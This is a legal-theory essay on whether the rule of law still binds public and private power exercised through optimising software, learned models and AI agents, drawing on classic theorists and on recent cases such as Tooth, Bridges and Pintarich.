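# Does the rule of law still constrain power exercised through automated optimisation?

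## What the rule of law requires, and what an optimising system does

The rule of law is the principle that public, general rules bind those who hold power, and that power-holders answer for breaches before independent courts. Ancient Greek writers already asked whether the best man or the best laws should govern. For most of the idea's history, the power it was meant to constrain belonged to people such as kings, ministers, tax collectors and police officers. Public bodies and companies now pass part of that power to computer systems, some of which work by automated optimisation, meaning that the computer chooses whatever action scores best on a stated target, such as savings, profit or predicted risk. Such a target includes no legal requirements unless someone adds them.

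Some lawyers hold that existing law already binds people who govern through automated optimisation, others that automation weakens the law's constraint on them, and a third group wants the systems themselves to obey the law. The disagreement is hard to judge without a fairly exact idea of what the rule of law requires and what optimisation does.

### The classic statements

A. V. Dicey, an English constitutional lawyer, gave the rule of law its most influential modern form in 1885, while the British state and its bureaucracy were growing. He held that the state may punish a person or take his goods only for a distinct breach of law, established before the ordinary courts. He also held that "every man, whatever be his rank or condition, is subject to the ordinary law". On this view, a prime minister who acts without legal justification is as liable as a constable, and following orders does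 not excuse a subordinate. Dicey cared more about remedies than about declarations of rights. He pointed to the French constitution of 1791, which proclaimed liberty of conscience and of the press but secured neither at the height of the Revolution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) objects that Dicey's equality hides a difference between officials and everyone else. Officials need extra powers, and the community needs extra restrictions on them. A private person may do anything the law does not forbid, but there is a good case for presuming that the state may do only what the law authorises. This difference matters a good deal for optimisation.

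In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements for rules that people can live by. Rules must be general, public, prospective (made before the conduct they apply to), intelligible, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. The eighth requirement, congruence, is that officials follow the rules as announced. Fuller's reason was partly moral, since he thought that judging someone by a secret or retroactive rule shows indifference to that person's ability to govern his own conduct.

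Fuller did not think this form of law suited every task of government. He distinguished "managerial direction" from government by general rules and doubted that court-like procedure could allocate economic resources well. A system that divides an inspection budget among factories looks more like management than legislation, so his list fits it awkwardly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, describing checklists drawn from rule-based government as inadequate for assessing automated decisions in general.

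In 1977, Joseph Raz deliberately defined the rule of law narrowly. His list of requirements overlaps with Fuller's and adds independent judges, fair hearings and accessible courts, but it excludes justice, democracy and human rights. Double Aspect's *Administrative Law’s Virtues and Vices* (2018), a legal blog post, recalls his comparison with a knife, which must be sharp to be useful, whether or not it is put to good use. Lord Bingham, a British judge, disagreed. He argued that a state that savagely persecutes a minority does not observe the rule of law, however carefully it drafts and applies its statutes. Raz had objected to views of this kind more than thirty years before Bingham's book, arguing that if the rule of law means the rule of good law, the phrase stands for a complete social philosophy and has no distinct use. On Raz's account, a system that accurately applies a cruel statute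 is unjust but does not violate the rule of law, while on Bingham's it may violate the rule of law as well.

Raz later emphasised what the government is trying to do. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, quotes this passage as his core idea: "The government acts arbitrarily when not trying to follow the law". The idea is hard to apply to automation because software that maximises savings is not trying to follow the law in any ordinary sense, so one has to ask whether the people who commissioned, built and run it are trying to follow the law.

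Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, complains that most of these lists neglect what people demand when they invoke the rule of law. Protesters in Pakistan wanted dismissed judges reinstated, and advocates for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay wanted hearings. He therefore sets ten procedural requirements beside Fuller's eight. The ten apply whenever a government imposes a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss, and they include an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to confront witnesses and to argue about what the rules mean, reasons that respond to those arguments, and an appeal.

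H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal positivist of the last century, described courts by their output, an authoritative ruling on whether someone broke a rule. Waldron objects that a secret proceeding without any hearing would fit that description, and so would a computer that was always right. Neither gives the affected person a chance to present her own view of the facts and the rules, and Waldron thinks that chance is part of treating her with dignity.

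### Rule by law

A government can keep many of these formalities without being bound by the law itself. This is rule by law, in which the ruler uses law as a tool for governing others. Thomas Hobbes recommended something close to it in the seventeenth century. He argued that the sovereign should publish common rules so that everyone knows what belongs to whom, but that those rules cannot bind the sovereign who makes them. Under the rule of law, by contrast, ruler and subjects have legal obligations to each other.

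The contrast is less sharp in practice. Even a ruler who uses law as a tool has to issue fairly clear and stable rules, and subjects gain something from being able to predict how those rules will apply. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* also disputes the contrast, arguing that a lawmaker who exempts herself from a law has merely made a bad law. That seems right for one exemption, but it is less convincing where no court can hold the ruler to any law, which is the case writers on rule by law mostly have in mind.

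A state can slide from the rule of law to rule by law without anyone intending it. Smuha (2024), in *The Rule of Law*, gives the example of the Dutch childcare-allowance affair, in which the tax authorities applied an anti-fraud law so strictly that they demanded disproportionate repayments from parents without proving that they had intended fraud. The officials thought they were enforcing the law, but they did serious harm, and for a time the courts too were reluctant to soften the result. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters, concluded in 2021 that several Dutch authorities had violated the rule of law. Smuha counts such negligence as rule by law, a judgement that relies on a thicker view of the rule of law, like Bingham's. A follower of Raz could instead say that the authorities had applied a harsh law harshly.

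### How law reaches the person in power

A principle cannot constrain anyone by itself. When a benefits agency wants to cut off a claimant's payments, for example, the law can constrain the agency only if five things are in place.

1. A public rule. The legislature publishes the conditions under which the agency may stop a payment, and the claimant can read them.
2. An official whom the rule binds. The caseworker may stop the payment only if the conditions hold, whatever her manager would prefer.
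3. A reason. The caseworker tells the claimant which condition she failed to meet, and on what evidence.
4. A court that can annul the decision. This is the work of judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body acted within its legal powers.
5. People who carry out the judgment, or who refuse an unlawful order in the first place. Someone in the payments office has to restart the money.

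No single theorist sets out the chain in this form. Fuller is concerned with the public rule, Dicey with the bound official, and Waldron with the reason. Most accounts include the power to annul. In *Les Verts* (1986), the European Court of Justice linked this power to the European Community's claim to be based on the rule of law. As Smuha recounts, the court held that neither member states nor Community institutions can escape review of their measures.

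Theorists mostly take for granted the people who carry out orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that law cannot rule without human help, just as a cannon cannot dominate anyone without a person to load and fire it, but adds that automation may complicate the point. Dicey's doctrine of personal liability gave subordinates a selfish motive to refuse illegal orders, which is perhaps a stronger safeguard than conscience.

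The links depend on one another. A claimant who is given no reasons for a decision has little to put before a court, and she remains unpaid if nobody carries out the court's judgment. Reasons and review make up most of contestability, which is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

This chain did not always hold before automation. The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson, whom Waldron quotes, noted occasions when the British government lost in court and accepted the defeat. But for many Indigenous peoples in Britain's former colonies, equality before the ordinary courts was largely a story the colonisers told. To judge automated power fairly, we have to compare it with that record.

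### Optimisation in symbols

An optimisation problem starts from an objective, the quantity that people set the system to raise or lower, and a set of available actions. Write x for an action, X for the set of actions open to the system, and f(x) for the score of action x. The system then solves:

maximise f(x), for x in X.

Designers can bring a legal limit into this problem in two ways. Let g(x) measure how far an action oversteps the limit, so that g(x) ≤ 0 means that the action is lawful. A hard constraint is a limit that the system may not cross, whatever it would gain:

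maximise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

A penalty term instead subtracts a cost from the objective when an action crosses the limit, so that crossing pays if the gain is large enough:

maximise f(x) − λ · max(0, g(x)).

Here λ is the price of each unit of overstepping.

In an invented example, a statute requires a benefits agency to give at least 14 days' notice before it stops a payment. The agency sets a system to choose a notice period of x days, from 0 to 30, that maximises savings of f(x) = 100 − 3x thousand euros. If the agency leaves the statute out, the system chooses 0 days and saves €100,000. Adding the statute as a hard constraint, 14 − x ≤ 0, makes the system choose 14 days, which saves €58,000.

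With a penalty term, whether the system obeys the rule depends on λ, the penalty for each missing day of notice. If λ is 2, giving no notice scores 100 − 28 = 72, which beats the 58 for obeying, so the system gives no notice. If λ is 4, giving no notice scores only 44, so the system gives the full 14 days. The switch comes at 3, where the penalty for a missing day equals the money it saves. A company that counts expected fines as a cost makes the same calculation.

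If the limit appears in neither form, the system's choice depends only on f and X. If Parliament raised the notice period from 14 days to 28, the system would still choose zero. The best-scoring action might happen to be lawful, but the statute would not have influenced the choice. Law affects such a system only through people who rewrite the objective, the constraints or the set of actions, or who overrule the output.

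An optimising system treats every action in the set X as available unless a constraint removes it. This presumption suits private citizens, who may do whatever no law forbids, but not a public body, which may act only with legal authority. Designers can correct this by including in X only the actions that a statute authorises. This is easy enough for an agency that chooses among four statutory sanctions, but it becomes much harder as the range of possible actions widens.

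Not every legal norm translates into a g(x). A numerical speed limit translates directly, but a programmer who picks a number for a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed has replaced a standard with a rule of her own making. Even a well-written constraint captures only the wording of the law, so the mathematics does not exclude loopholes. An agency that posts notices to addresses it knows are out of date may satisfy the software's 14-day condition while defeating the purpose of giving notice.

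### Coded rules, learned models and AI agents

The systems that public bodies and companies use differ in how they arrive at an action, and they strain the chain in different places.

Coded rules are rules that people write into software. One example is a roadside system that measures a car's speed and issues a fine above 120 km/h, the limit on Belgian motorways. This system doesn't optimise anything, but an authority would be optimising if it chose the camera sites that bring in the most money. An expert can usually retrace the steps of a coded rule, so the authority can give a reason for its decision. But programmers have to settle the statute's ambiguities in advance, and the software then applies their reading to every case. If that reading is wrong, the rule in force is no longer the one the legislature published, which is a large-scale failure of Fuller's congruence. Code can also block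 an act outright instead of forbidding it, which the legal theorist Roger Brownsword calls technological management.

A learned model derives its decision rule from data. To build one that detects welfare fraud, an agency might collect the files of past applicants, label each as fraudulent or honest, and let an algorithm adjust the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The agency then chooses a risk score above which it investigates. The algorithm optimises for accuracy and the agency uses the model to save money, and neither objective includes legal requirements by default.

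An optimising system puts the most strain on the requirement to give reasons. The model finds correlations, but "your file resembles those of past offenders" is not a condition in any benefits statute. In *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Greenstein (2021) attributes the opacity of such systems to their great complexity and to the law itself, which often shields their workings from view. A legislature could remove that legal protection, but the complexity would remain. Even so, an agency can limit what it uses a score for.

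An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little step-by-step human direction. A city council might tell one to cut its purchasing costs and leave it to find suppliers, negotiate and place orders. The formulas above fit agents only loosely, since an agent may work from a goal in ordinary language without computing an explicit f(x). The point about missing limits still applies, because a procurement rule does not guide an agent's choices unless it appears in the agent's instructions, training or controls.

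Agents put the most strain on the two links that consist of people. Between the goal and the order, there may be no official who knows the procurement rules and feels bound by them, and no clerk who could refuse to sign. People often demand a "human in the loop" to put such a person back. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, this demand reflects an old assumption that someone would always be available to carry out the law. Whether that person really checks anything depends on her time, knowledge and authority.

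### Does the principle cover private power?

Many of the most capable optimising systems belong to companies, and theorists disagree about how far the rule of law applies to companies. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that companies must obey the law like anybody else, which Dicey's principle of legal equality already implies and hardly anyone disputes. The second is that a company with power over people owes them published rules, reasons, and a fair hearing before it imposes a serious loss, much as a government does.

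Waldron's ten requirements apply to losses that a government imposes. Smuha accepts that the rule of law matters between private parties but confines her analysis to public authorities. A 2004 report by the United Nations Secretary-General, which Greenstein quotes, is broader and makes "all persons, institutions and entities, public and private" accountable to publicly promulgated laws. But that wording supports only the modest claim that everyone answers to the law. Theorists who want to make a stronger claim have concentrated on employment, where a manager can have more power over a worker's day than most officials do.

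The boundary between public and private power has also become less clear, because private firms design much of the technology governments use to make decisions. When an agency acts on a score from a company's fraud model, the agency still needs legal authority, and the claimant can demand to see that authority. A company that uses the same model on its own customers needs no such authority, so customers who object have to find a specific law it has broken.

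## The view that existing law already binds automated power

The simplest view is that automation changes little, because the law binds whoever uses a tool, and a computer is a tool. A minister who stops a pension through software needs the same legal power as one who stops it by letter, and the pensioner can challenge either decision in the same court. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) write in *Evolving AI-based automation* that the basic legal requirements for public decisions in European administration "remain unchanged", however fast the technology develops.

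Two British tax cases illustrate this view, because the judges settled disputes involving computers at HMRC, the tax authority, without needing a statute about AI. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a computer had issued a £100 penalty for a late return. The statute required an officer to impose the penalty, so the tribunal concluded that HMRC could not automate the step. In *Tooth* (2021), a taxpayer had entered a loss in the free-text space of a return instead of the box that HMRC wanted. HMRC argued that the return was deliberately inaccurate because a computer reads each box separately. The Supreme Court answered that a document in English does not change its meaning because a computer reads it.

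Those cases involved fairly simple software. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that the same holds for machine-learning models. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) imagine American agencies using such models to decide individual cases and even to choose regulations. They conclude that this can "comfortably fit" within existing doctrine, but add that legality is only one test of whether an agency should do it.

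### Delegation

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may hand some of it to an agency, but only with an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have been very lenient in applying this test and have accepted an instruction to act in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a learned model easily passes, because it cannot run without an objective, and a goal precise enough for a computer to maximise is more intelligible than "the public interest".

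Giving the power to a machine is harder to justify. The Supreme Court has condemned laws that let private parties make binding rules, and a machine seems even further from Congress than a trade association. Coglianese and Lehr reply that delegating to private parties is objectionable because they pursue their own interests, whereas an algorithm optimises whatever officials specify. Officials also write the options the system chooses from, and they can reject its choice or switch the system off.

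On this view, an automated system is a measuring instrument. Officials who use a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish have not delegated any power to it. Similarly, in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), an appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company's audience figures in its rules on station ownership, because the Commission still decided what the public interest required.

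The comparison works only if officials make the value judgements. Unlike a thermometer, which has one correct reading, a model that picks benefit claimants for investigation has no correct output until someone decides how many honest claimants the agency may investigate to catch one fraudulent one. If an official decides that, the model is arguably an instrument. But if the supplier's engineer left the number at a default, nobody with legal authority decided it. A precise objective is not necessarily lawful either. "Minimise spending" is clear, but it is not what a benefits statute requires of an agency.

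Coglianese and Lehr concede that when a system issues rules at high speed, officials may be unable to watch its output in real time, and so can only correct or disable the system afterwards. They think this will usually be good enough.

Most statutes do not mention algorithms and authorise "the Secretary" to act. Coglianese and Lehr see no general bar to the Secretary using a model, since she already relies on subordinates whom she can overrule. They also expected judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, but warned that the doctrine might change. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what such statutes allow.

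### Due process

The government must also follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court extended this protection to welfare benefits and gave recipients the right to appear before the deciding official. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits on paperwork alone. Under the *Mathews* test, a court weighs three things:

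- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how far more procedure would reduce it;
- what that procedure would cost the government.

Coglianese and Lehr expect learned models to do well on this test in most settings, but accept that *Goldberg* may still rule them out for state welfare benefits. A model is cheap to run on a large programme, and its developers can estimate its error rate on test data before anyone relies on it. Courts have accepted error rates of 3.3 and 4.4 per cent and rejected rates of about 50 per cent and above. They have been inconsistent about rates in between. One court called 18.96 per cent a slight risk, while another treated 11.67 per cent as high. Coglianese and Lehr infer from these cases that a model with an error rate below 5 per cent would probably pass.

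They see a problem with the comparison because the courts' figures count only decisions reversed on appeal, which leaves out everyone who was wronged and never appealed. They suggest that agencies leave time between the prediction and the loss, so that people can ask for a hearing and the agency can collect data on reversals.

A second problem is that a model with a low overall error rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 are ineligible, with a model that errs on 4 per cent of the eligible and 4 per cent of the ineligible. It wrongly flags 3,920 of the 98,000 eligible people and correctly flags 1,920 of the 2,000 ineligible people. The overall error rate is 4 per cent, but if the agency stops the payments of everyone flagged, about two-thirds of those who lose their money (3,920 of 5,840) were entitled to it. A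 court concerned with wrongful losses should look at that share, not the overall error rate. Coglianese and Lehr do mention that developers can report different kinds of error separately, and they warn that an agency could deliberately change the balance between them.

They consider cross-examination the more serious difficulty, because few claimants or their lawyers could find a flaw in a model or its data. They propose that independent statisticians review the system, probably in a public rule-making process before the agency adopts it. That may meet the *Mathews* test, but it would not satisfy Waldron, who wants the affected person herself to be heard.

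Coglianese has since moved some way towards this concern. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023), he complains that the *Mathews* test almost entirely ignores whether the government listens to people. He still opposes a right to a human decision, because it would also expose people to human error and bias. He proposes that courts consider a right to human empathy, under which agencies would offer contact and help to people whose cases a machine decides. It is unclear what this right would add for a claimant if the official offering help could not change the result.

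### Equal treatment

Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), someone who challenges a federal policy as unconstitutional because it falls harder on one race must also show a purpose to discriminate. Challengers usually show that purpose by pointing to a classification that favours one group, such as the 20 extra points that a university gave every applicant from an underrepresented minority in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003).

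According to Coglianese and Lehr, a learned model that includes race among its variables will seldom work like that. Race interacts with many other variables, so it may raise one person's score and lower the score of another person of the same race. The designers also cannot easily foresee what adding race will do, so a court cannot infer bad intent merely because they added it.

Their case is weakest in its treatment of test data. They accept test data as a reasonable guide to how often a model will err in use when they discuss due process, but when they turn to discrimination, they say that a racial disparity in the test data does not make a disparity in use foreseeable, because the two populations may differ. An agency can hardly rely on its test data to satisfy due process and then reject the same data when accused of discrimination.

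They also use opacity as a defence, writing that even if a model did treat one race uniformly worse, nobody could establish this by examining it. If that were right, the constitutional guarantee would remain law, but challengers could rarely enforce it. Coglianese reaches the same legal conclusion in 2023, provided equal protection doctrine does not change much. He also makes the better point that designers can adjust a model to reduce bias, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, while nobody can do that to an official's unconscious prejudices.

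### Reasons and transparency

American courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" agency decisions, so an agency has to give reasons. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, say that an agency can find those reasons in an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. In his later chapter, Coglianese says that an agency could name the type of algorithm, disclose its objective and show that its results are at least as good as those of the existing process. Similarly, an inspector who fines a food company for warm storage must show that her thermometer is accurate, but she does not have to explain how it works.

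He also relies on judicial deference. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric*, the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science within its own field. Agencies would still have to show that they had considered the main design options and that the system worked as intended.

Reasons of this kind justify the agency's reliance on a model, but they don't explain why the model gave a particular claimant her score, which she would need to know to contest it. They also illustrate a limit of the whole argument. Coglianese and Lehr show on most points that American law permits learned models, but this doesn't settle whether the law constrains the officials who use them. In places the models pass legal review only because judges require so little.

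### Consistency and records

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) answers that automation can itself control officials, and suggests that machine learning, responsibly used, might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than present practice does. Human adjudicators set a low standard. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security Administration office, some of whom granted fewer than 10 per cent of disability claims and others more than 90 per cent. Unless their caseloads differed just as widely, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the claim.

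Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a similar argument in his 2023 lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance*. He points out that a person who decides immigration or welfare cases cannot check each decision against all the earlier ones, and may act on a whim without noticing. Software can apply the same rules every time. Engineers can also build it to leave an audit trail, so that the authority can give reasons and a reviewer can reconstruct what happened.

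*The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) lists six benefits of automation and pairs each with a risk. An audit trail is of little use if the system is too opaque for anyone to follow it. A consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it averaged welfare recipients' incomes and demanded money that many did not owe. Efficient software may be too rigid for unusual cases.

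Whether automation supports the rule of law depends partly on the type of system. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2019) examined coded rules and systems that infer rules from historical data, across several countries, and concluded that automation can both enhance and detract from rule of law values. The argument that automation improves consistency and record-keeping is strongest for coded rules, because a lawyer can compare the rule in the log with the statute. A learned model's log may record every input and the final score without containing a legal reason. The model gives identical files the same result until the agency retrains it, after which the result may change.

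Zalnieriute and colleagues also give an example of automation done well, which Sales quotes. The Swedish student finance board fully automates some decisions, including some about loan repayments. The law requires its officers to take responsibility for these decisions, edit the standard wording and sign it, and people handle the appeals. This is encouraging, though published rules probably suit loan repayment better than fraud detection.

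### Fitting English public law to software

Sales explains that English judges developed public law by controlling individual officials and had no concept of the state as a legal actor. Judges have since stretched the law to cover large bureaucracies. Under the *Carltona* principle, for instance, a civil servant's decision on a minister's behalf counts as the minister's own. This history gives Sales some hope that the law can adapt to automation, though he admits that automation presents more acute difficulties.

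A public body must first establish that it has the power to automate. *Khan Properties* shows that it may lack this power. Sales suggests that judges could draw on the case law about delegation, or on a public body's implied power to do what is reasonably incidental to its functions. He would prefer Parliament to settle the matter expressly, but doubts that it has the time.

Other doctrines concern a decision-maker's state of mind. A court may ask whether an official took something irrelevant into account, had an improper motive or acted in bad faith. A learned model that uses a postcode has not judged it relevant in the way a caseworker would, so judges will have to work out what relevance means and why it matters.

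English discrimination law may be stricter than the American doctrine. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public authority generally cannot justify treating someone worse because of her sex or race, but it may be able to justify a neutral policy that affects one group more. Sales observes that a model built to predict reoffending looks neutral as a system. But if it uses a person's ethnicity to reach its prediction, it treats her partly because of her ethnicity. A model that passes the test proposed by Coglianese and Lehr might therefore be unlawful in Britain.

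Sales has "no doubt" that the substantive law will cope, although he expects it to be difficult to apply. Two decisions of the Court of Appeal in 2020 support him. *Johnson* concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. To keep the monthly calculation simple enough to automate, the regulations counted whatever wages arrived within each period. When a weekend or bank holiday moved a payday, two salaries could fall into one period, and the claimant's benefit dropped sharply. The government defended the arrangement by citing the needs of a system that served millions, but the court held the arrangement irrational.

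*Bridges* concerned the use of facial recognition software by police in South Wales to scan crowds. The court held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also held that the force should have checked the software for racial bias, and that the developer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force's failure to do so. Part of the unlawfulness came from the officers' discretion, which suggests that keeping a person involved is not always a safeguard.

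Even so, Sales does not believe that judicial review, or any other single mechanism, is enough. He reports the criticism that nothing compels hard-pressed authorities to follow Britain's voluntary guidance on AI. He had earlier proposed an expert commission with confidential access to suppliers' code, because public bodies often lack the skill to assess what they buy. He is thus confident in the legal principles, but much less sure that present institutions can discover when an authority has broken them.

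### Is there always someone responsible?

The view rests on the premise that a court can trace every automated decision to a responsible person. A legislature can easily secure this formally by naming someone. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. After *Khan Properties*, Parliament went further and allowed HMRC to do by computer anything that a tax officer may do. Since 2020, then, a court reviewing an automated tax penalty can hold HMRC itself to the law without having to find an officer.

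The stronger claim is that a person really makes the decision or has a real chance to stop it. Coglianese and Lehr need this claim because their answer on delegation is that officials set the objective and can shut the system down. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also needed it in *Loomis*, where it upheld a sentence although the judge had seen a risk score from a secret algorithm. The court reasoned that the score was not decisive and that the judge had exercised his own judgment. Sales warns, however, that people may trust a system's output too readily, in which case the person in the loop does little more than sign off.

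Requiring a human decision can also hurt the people the law should protect. In *Pintarich*, an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion. The letter therefore recorded no decision, and an officer was free to make a less generous one later. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with automation. His position seems better for the rule of law, since the majority's lets an agency go back on letters it has sent. The issue may matter more as automation spreads, and *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) describes government plans to reduce manual intervention.

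Three kinds of evidence would count against the premise:

- A court turns away a person whom an automated system has harmed, on the ground that nobody made a decision it could annul. *Pintarich* comes close, and legislation could close the gap.
- Officials who have the formal power to overrule a system prove unable to use it. Researchers could test this by planting known errors among a system's outputs and counting how many the reviewing officials catch.
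- A court orders an authority to bring a system within the law, and neither the authority nor its supplier can make the system comply or switch it off.

The second finding would not refute the formal version, because a court could still hold the authority liable. The third would be more serious, since even a successful lawsuit would not change how the authority used its power. None of the cases Sales discusses is of that kind. An unlawful scheme that ran for years under publicly known officials would not refute the premise either, though it would show that the courts had acted too slowly.

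## The view that automation weakens the law's hold on power

Several legal theorists think automation weakens the law's hold on power even if a court can always find an official who answers for an automated decision, because automation changes what happens long before anyone reaches a court. They disagree about whether people lose the chance to disobey a rule or the chance to dispute what it means. The most pessimistic think lawmakers are authorising a kind of power that no court will be able to judge.

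### Taking away the choice

A golf club that wants its members to keep their carts on the path can make a rule and fine anyone who breaks it, or it can buy carts whose satellite positioning prevents them from leaving the path. The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword uses such carts to illustrate technological management. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025), a sympathetic critique of Brownsword and others, explains why he thinks the carts differ in kind from the fine.

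A rule relies on the golfer's judgement. She can weigh it against her reasons for leaving the path, break it and accept the penalty, or argue that the committee had no power to make it. With the new cart, she has nothing to weigh. In Brownsword's view, the club has changed what golfers can do instead of telling them what they ought to do. Technological management thus limits a person as a hard constraint limits an optimising system, by removing actions from the set X.

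This matters to the law because people who break a rule give others a chance to correct it. If a driver leaves the path to reach a player who has collapsed, a sensible committee will excuse her and may write an exception into the rule. A cart that cannot leave the path will stop at the edge, unless its designer allowed for emergencies. Nobody has broken a rule, so the driver has no case in which to argue for an exception. Ződi and Bódig accept this part of the argument, saying that courts lose some of their ability to steer the law's development where code makes violations nearly impossible.

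William Lucy, another legal theorist, announced the "death of law" in a 2022 article. On his account, modern law treats people as interchangeable abstract persons, judges them all by the same general standards and accepts only a few excuses. Technological management has none of these features, because it doesn't judge anyone. Lucy therefore expects traditional law to end up in the "dustbin of history" as technological management spreads. Brownsword is more cautious and treats the end of law as one possible scenario.

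Walls and locked doors have always removed choices, and hardly anyone thinks they threaten the rule of law. But software can also block acts that no wall could stop, such as making a payment or publishing a sentence, and its owner can change the settings overnight.

The argument is also mainly about people who are subject to power, whereas the rule of law exists to bind the people who hold it. An agency could use technological management on its own staff, for example with payment software that prevents caseworkers from stopping a pension until someone has sent the required notice. That would strengthen the law's hold on caseworkers but would not bind whoever controls the settings, so much depends on whether anyone can take that person to court.

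### Fixing one reading in advance

The Brussels legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that the rule of law depends on the vagueness of statutes. Lawyers often treat this vagueness as a defect.

A statute might let an agency cut the benefit of anyone who refuses "suitable" work. An official must then interpret that word, for example by deciding whether a job two hours away is suitable, and the claimant can propose a different reading. Because the wording allows both readings, the official owes her a reason for choosing one. Under the rule of law, an independent court has the final say. Hildebrandt says that if the agency had it instead, this would be rule by law. Such decisions are contestable because the wording is open to interpretation and a court outside the administration settles disputes about it.

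A programmer who automates the statute has to replace its open terms with exact ones, because the rule must be put into if-then form. "Suitable" might become a commute of under 90 minutes and at least a certain wage. Hildebrandt writes that code folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". A legislature, an agency and a court normally take these steps separately, so each can notice the others' mistakes.

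Hildebrandt extends the point to systems that contain a learned model, because people still set in advance the score at which the system stops a payment.

She describes the result as freezing the future and scaling the past. The code can't adapt to events its programmers didn't foresee, and it applies what they learned from old cases to a growing number of new ones. Programmers can keep adding exceptions, but she expects this to produce endlessly complicated decision trees that still fail to cover new events. Retraining a model on fresh data only partly helps, because developers never have data from the future. People also change their behaviour once they know what a system measures, which makes the old data less predictive.

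Hildebrandt argues that legal certainty requires more than the mechanical consistency that fixed readings provide. When an unexpected event upsets a contract, for instance, a reasonable reading of its terms may require the parties to adjust what they expected of each other. She considers this adaptability a strength of written law, which can still keep people's expectations in line with past and future decisions. Certainty is also only one aim of law, alongside justice and the policy goals that legislatures pursue, and a system that always put certainty first would be following rules for their own sake.

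Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that text and code differ so sharply. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025), he points out that litigants cannot dispute everything. A supreme court can't question its own jurisdiction without undermining itself, and anyone who wants a remedy must restate her complaint in legal terms. At this level, he argues, law "functions exactly like code". That is true of a legal system's foundations, but a claimant who has lost her benefit seldom challenges those. She wants to argue about the word "suitable", which an ordinary court allows her to do.

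Hildebrandt accepts that courts can still review what such systems do, and foresees a surge of lawsuits from people whose cases the code has misclassified. In *Tooth*, the UK Supreme Court refused to let HMRC's software settle what a taxpayer's English sentences meant. People can still challenge a coded rule, but they may have to do so after it has been applied against them, and only those who know that the code contains a disputable interpretation of the law and can afford to sue will get that far.

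### Six principles under strain

Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, examines the worry more concretely by asking how automation can damage each of six principles from EU law. Most of her examples are systems that authorities in democracies have deployed. For several principles, she first gives a reason to expect automation to help.

Legality requires public authorities to obey the law and apply it proportionately. Software could help by preventing officials from departing from the rules, but somebody must first turn the rules into code. Belgian law, for example, lets migrants apply for a residence permit in "exceptional circumstances". The legislature left the phrase open so that officials could respond to events it had not foreseen, but a programmer would have to list those events in advance. Rigid rules can also work badly, as they did in Indiana, which launched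 a plan in 2006 to automate eligibility checks for food stamps and other welfare programmes. The rules treated any slip in the application process, even a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate. The applicant then lost the benefit, and caseworkers could not easily put this right.

Under the principle of legal certainty, people should be able to foresee how an authority will treat them. Poland began sorting unemployed people into profiles by computer partly because local offices had been doing it inconsistently. The Polish NGO Panoptykon found that the share of people in each profile still varied widely between offices, in part because officials and claimants understood the standard questions differently. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so one counsellor said she would pick "health restrictions" or "too much competition" instead. In Sweden, a flaw in a system that checked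 unemployment benefits wrongly stopped payments to about 70,000 people. Even if the software ran the faulty code consistently, nobody could have planned for the result. A further problem with learned models is that a person's treatment depends on how closely she resembles others, which she can hardly know beforehand.

The principle of non-arbitrariness requires officials to use a power for its proper purpose and to justify what they do. Automation reduces caseworkers' discretion, which leaves less room for whim or corruption. Smuha objects that the discretion merely moves to the system's designers, often employees of a private company, who choose what the system will optimise. Targets can also distort the work of the officials who remain. Indiana measured how quickly its call centres closed cases, and staff could improve the figures by denying an application and telling the person to apply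 again. The applicant then had to wait another 30 or 60 days.

Officials may also find it safer to follow a system than to overrule it. Police in Berlin use KrimPro, software that predicts where burglaries will happen. One interviewee told researchers that following a prediction carried no personal risk, even if it seemed stupid. The researchers added that officers who reject a prediction look bad if extra patrols might have prevented a later burglary. Yet a comparative study found that Dutch police worked with their own prediction system on more equal terms. The study attributed the difference to each organisation's social norms rather than to the technology, which suggests that managers can reduce this deference.

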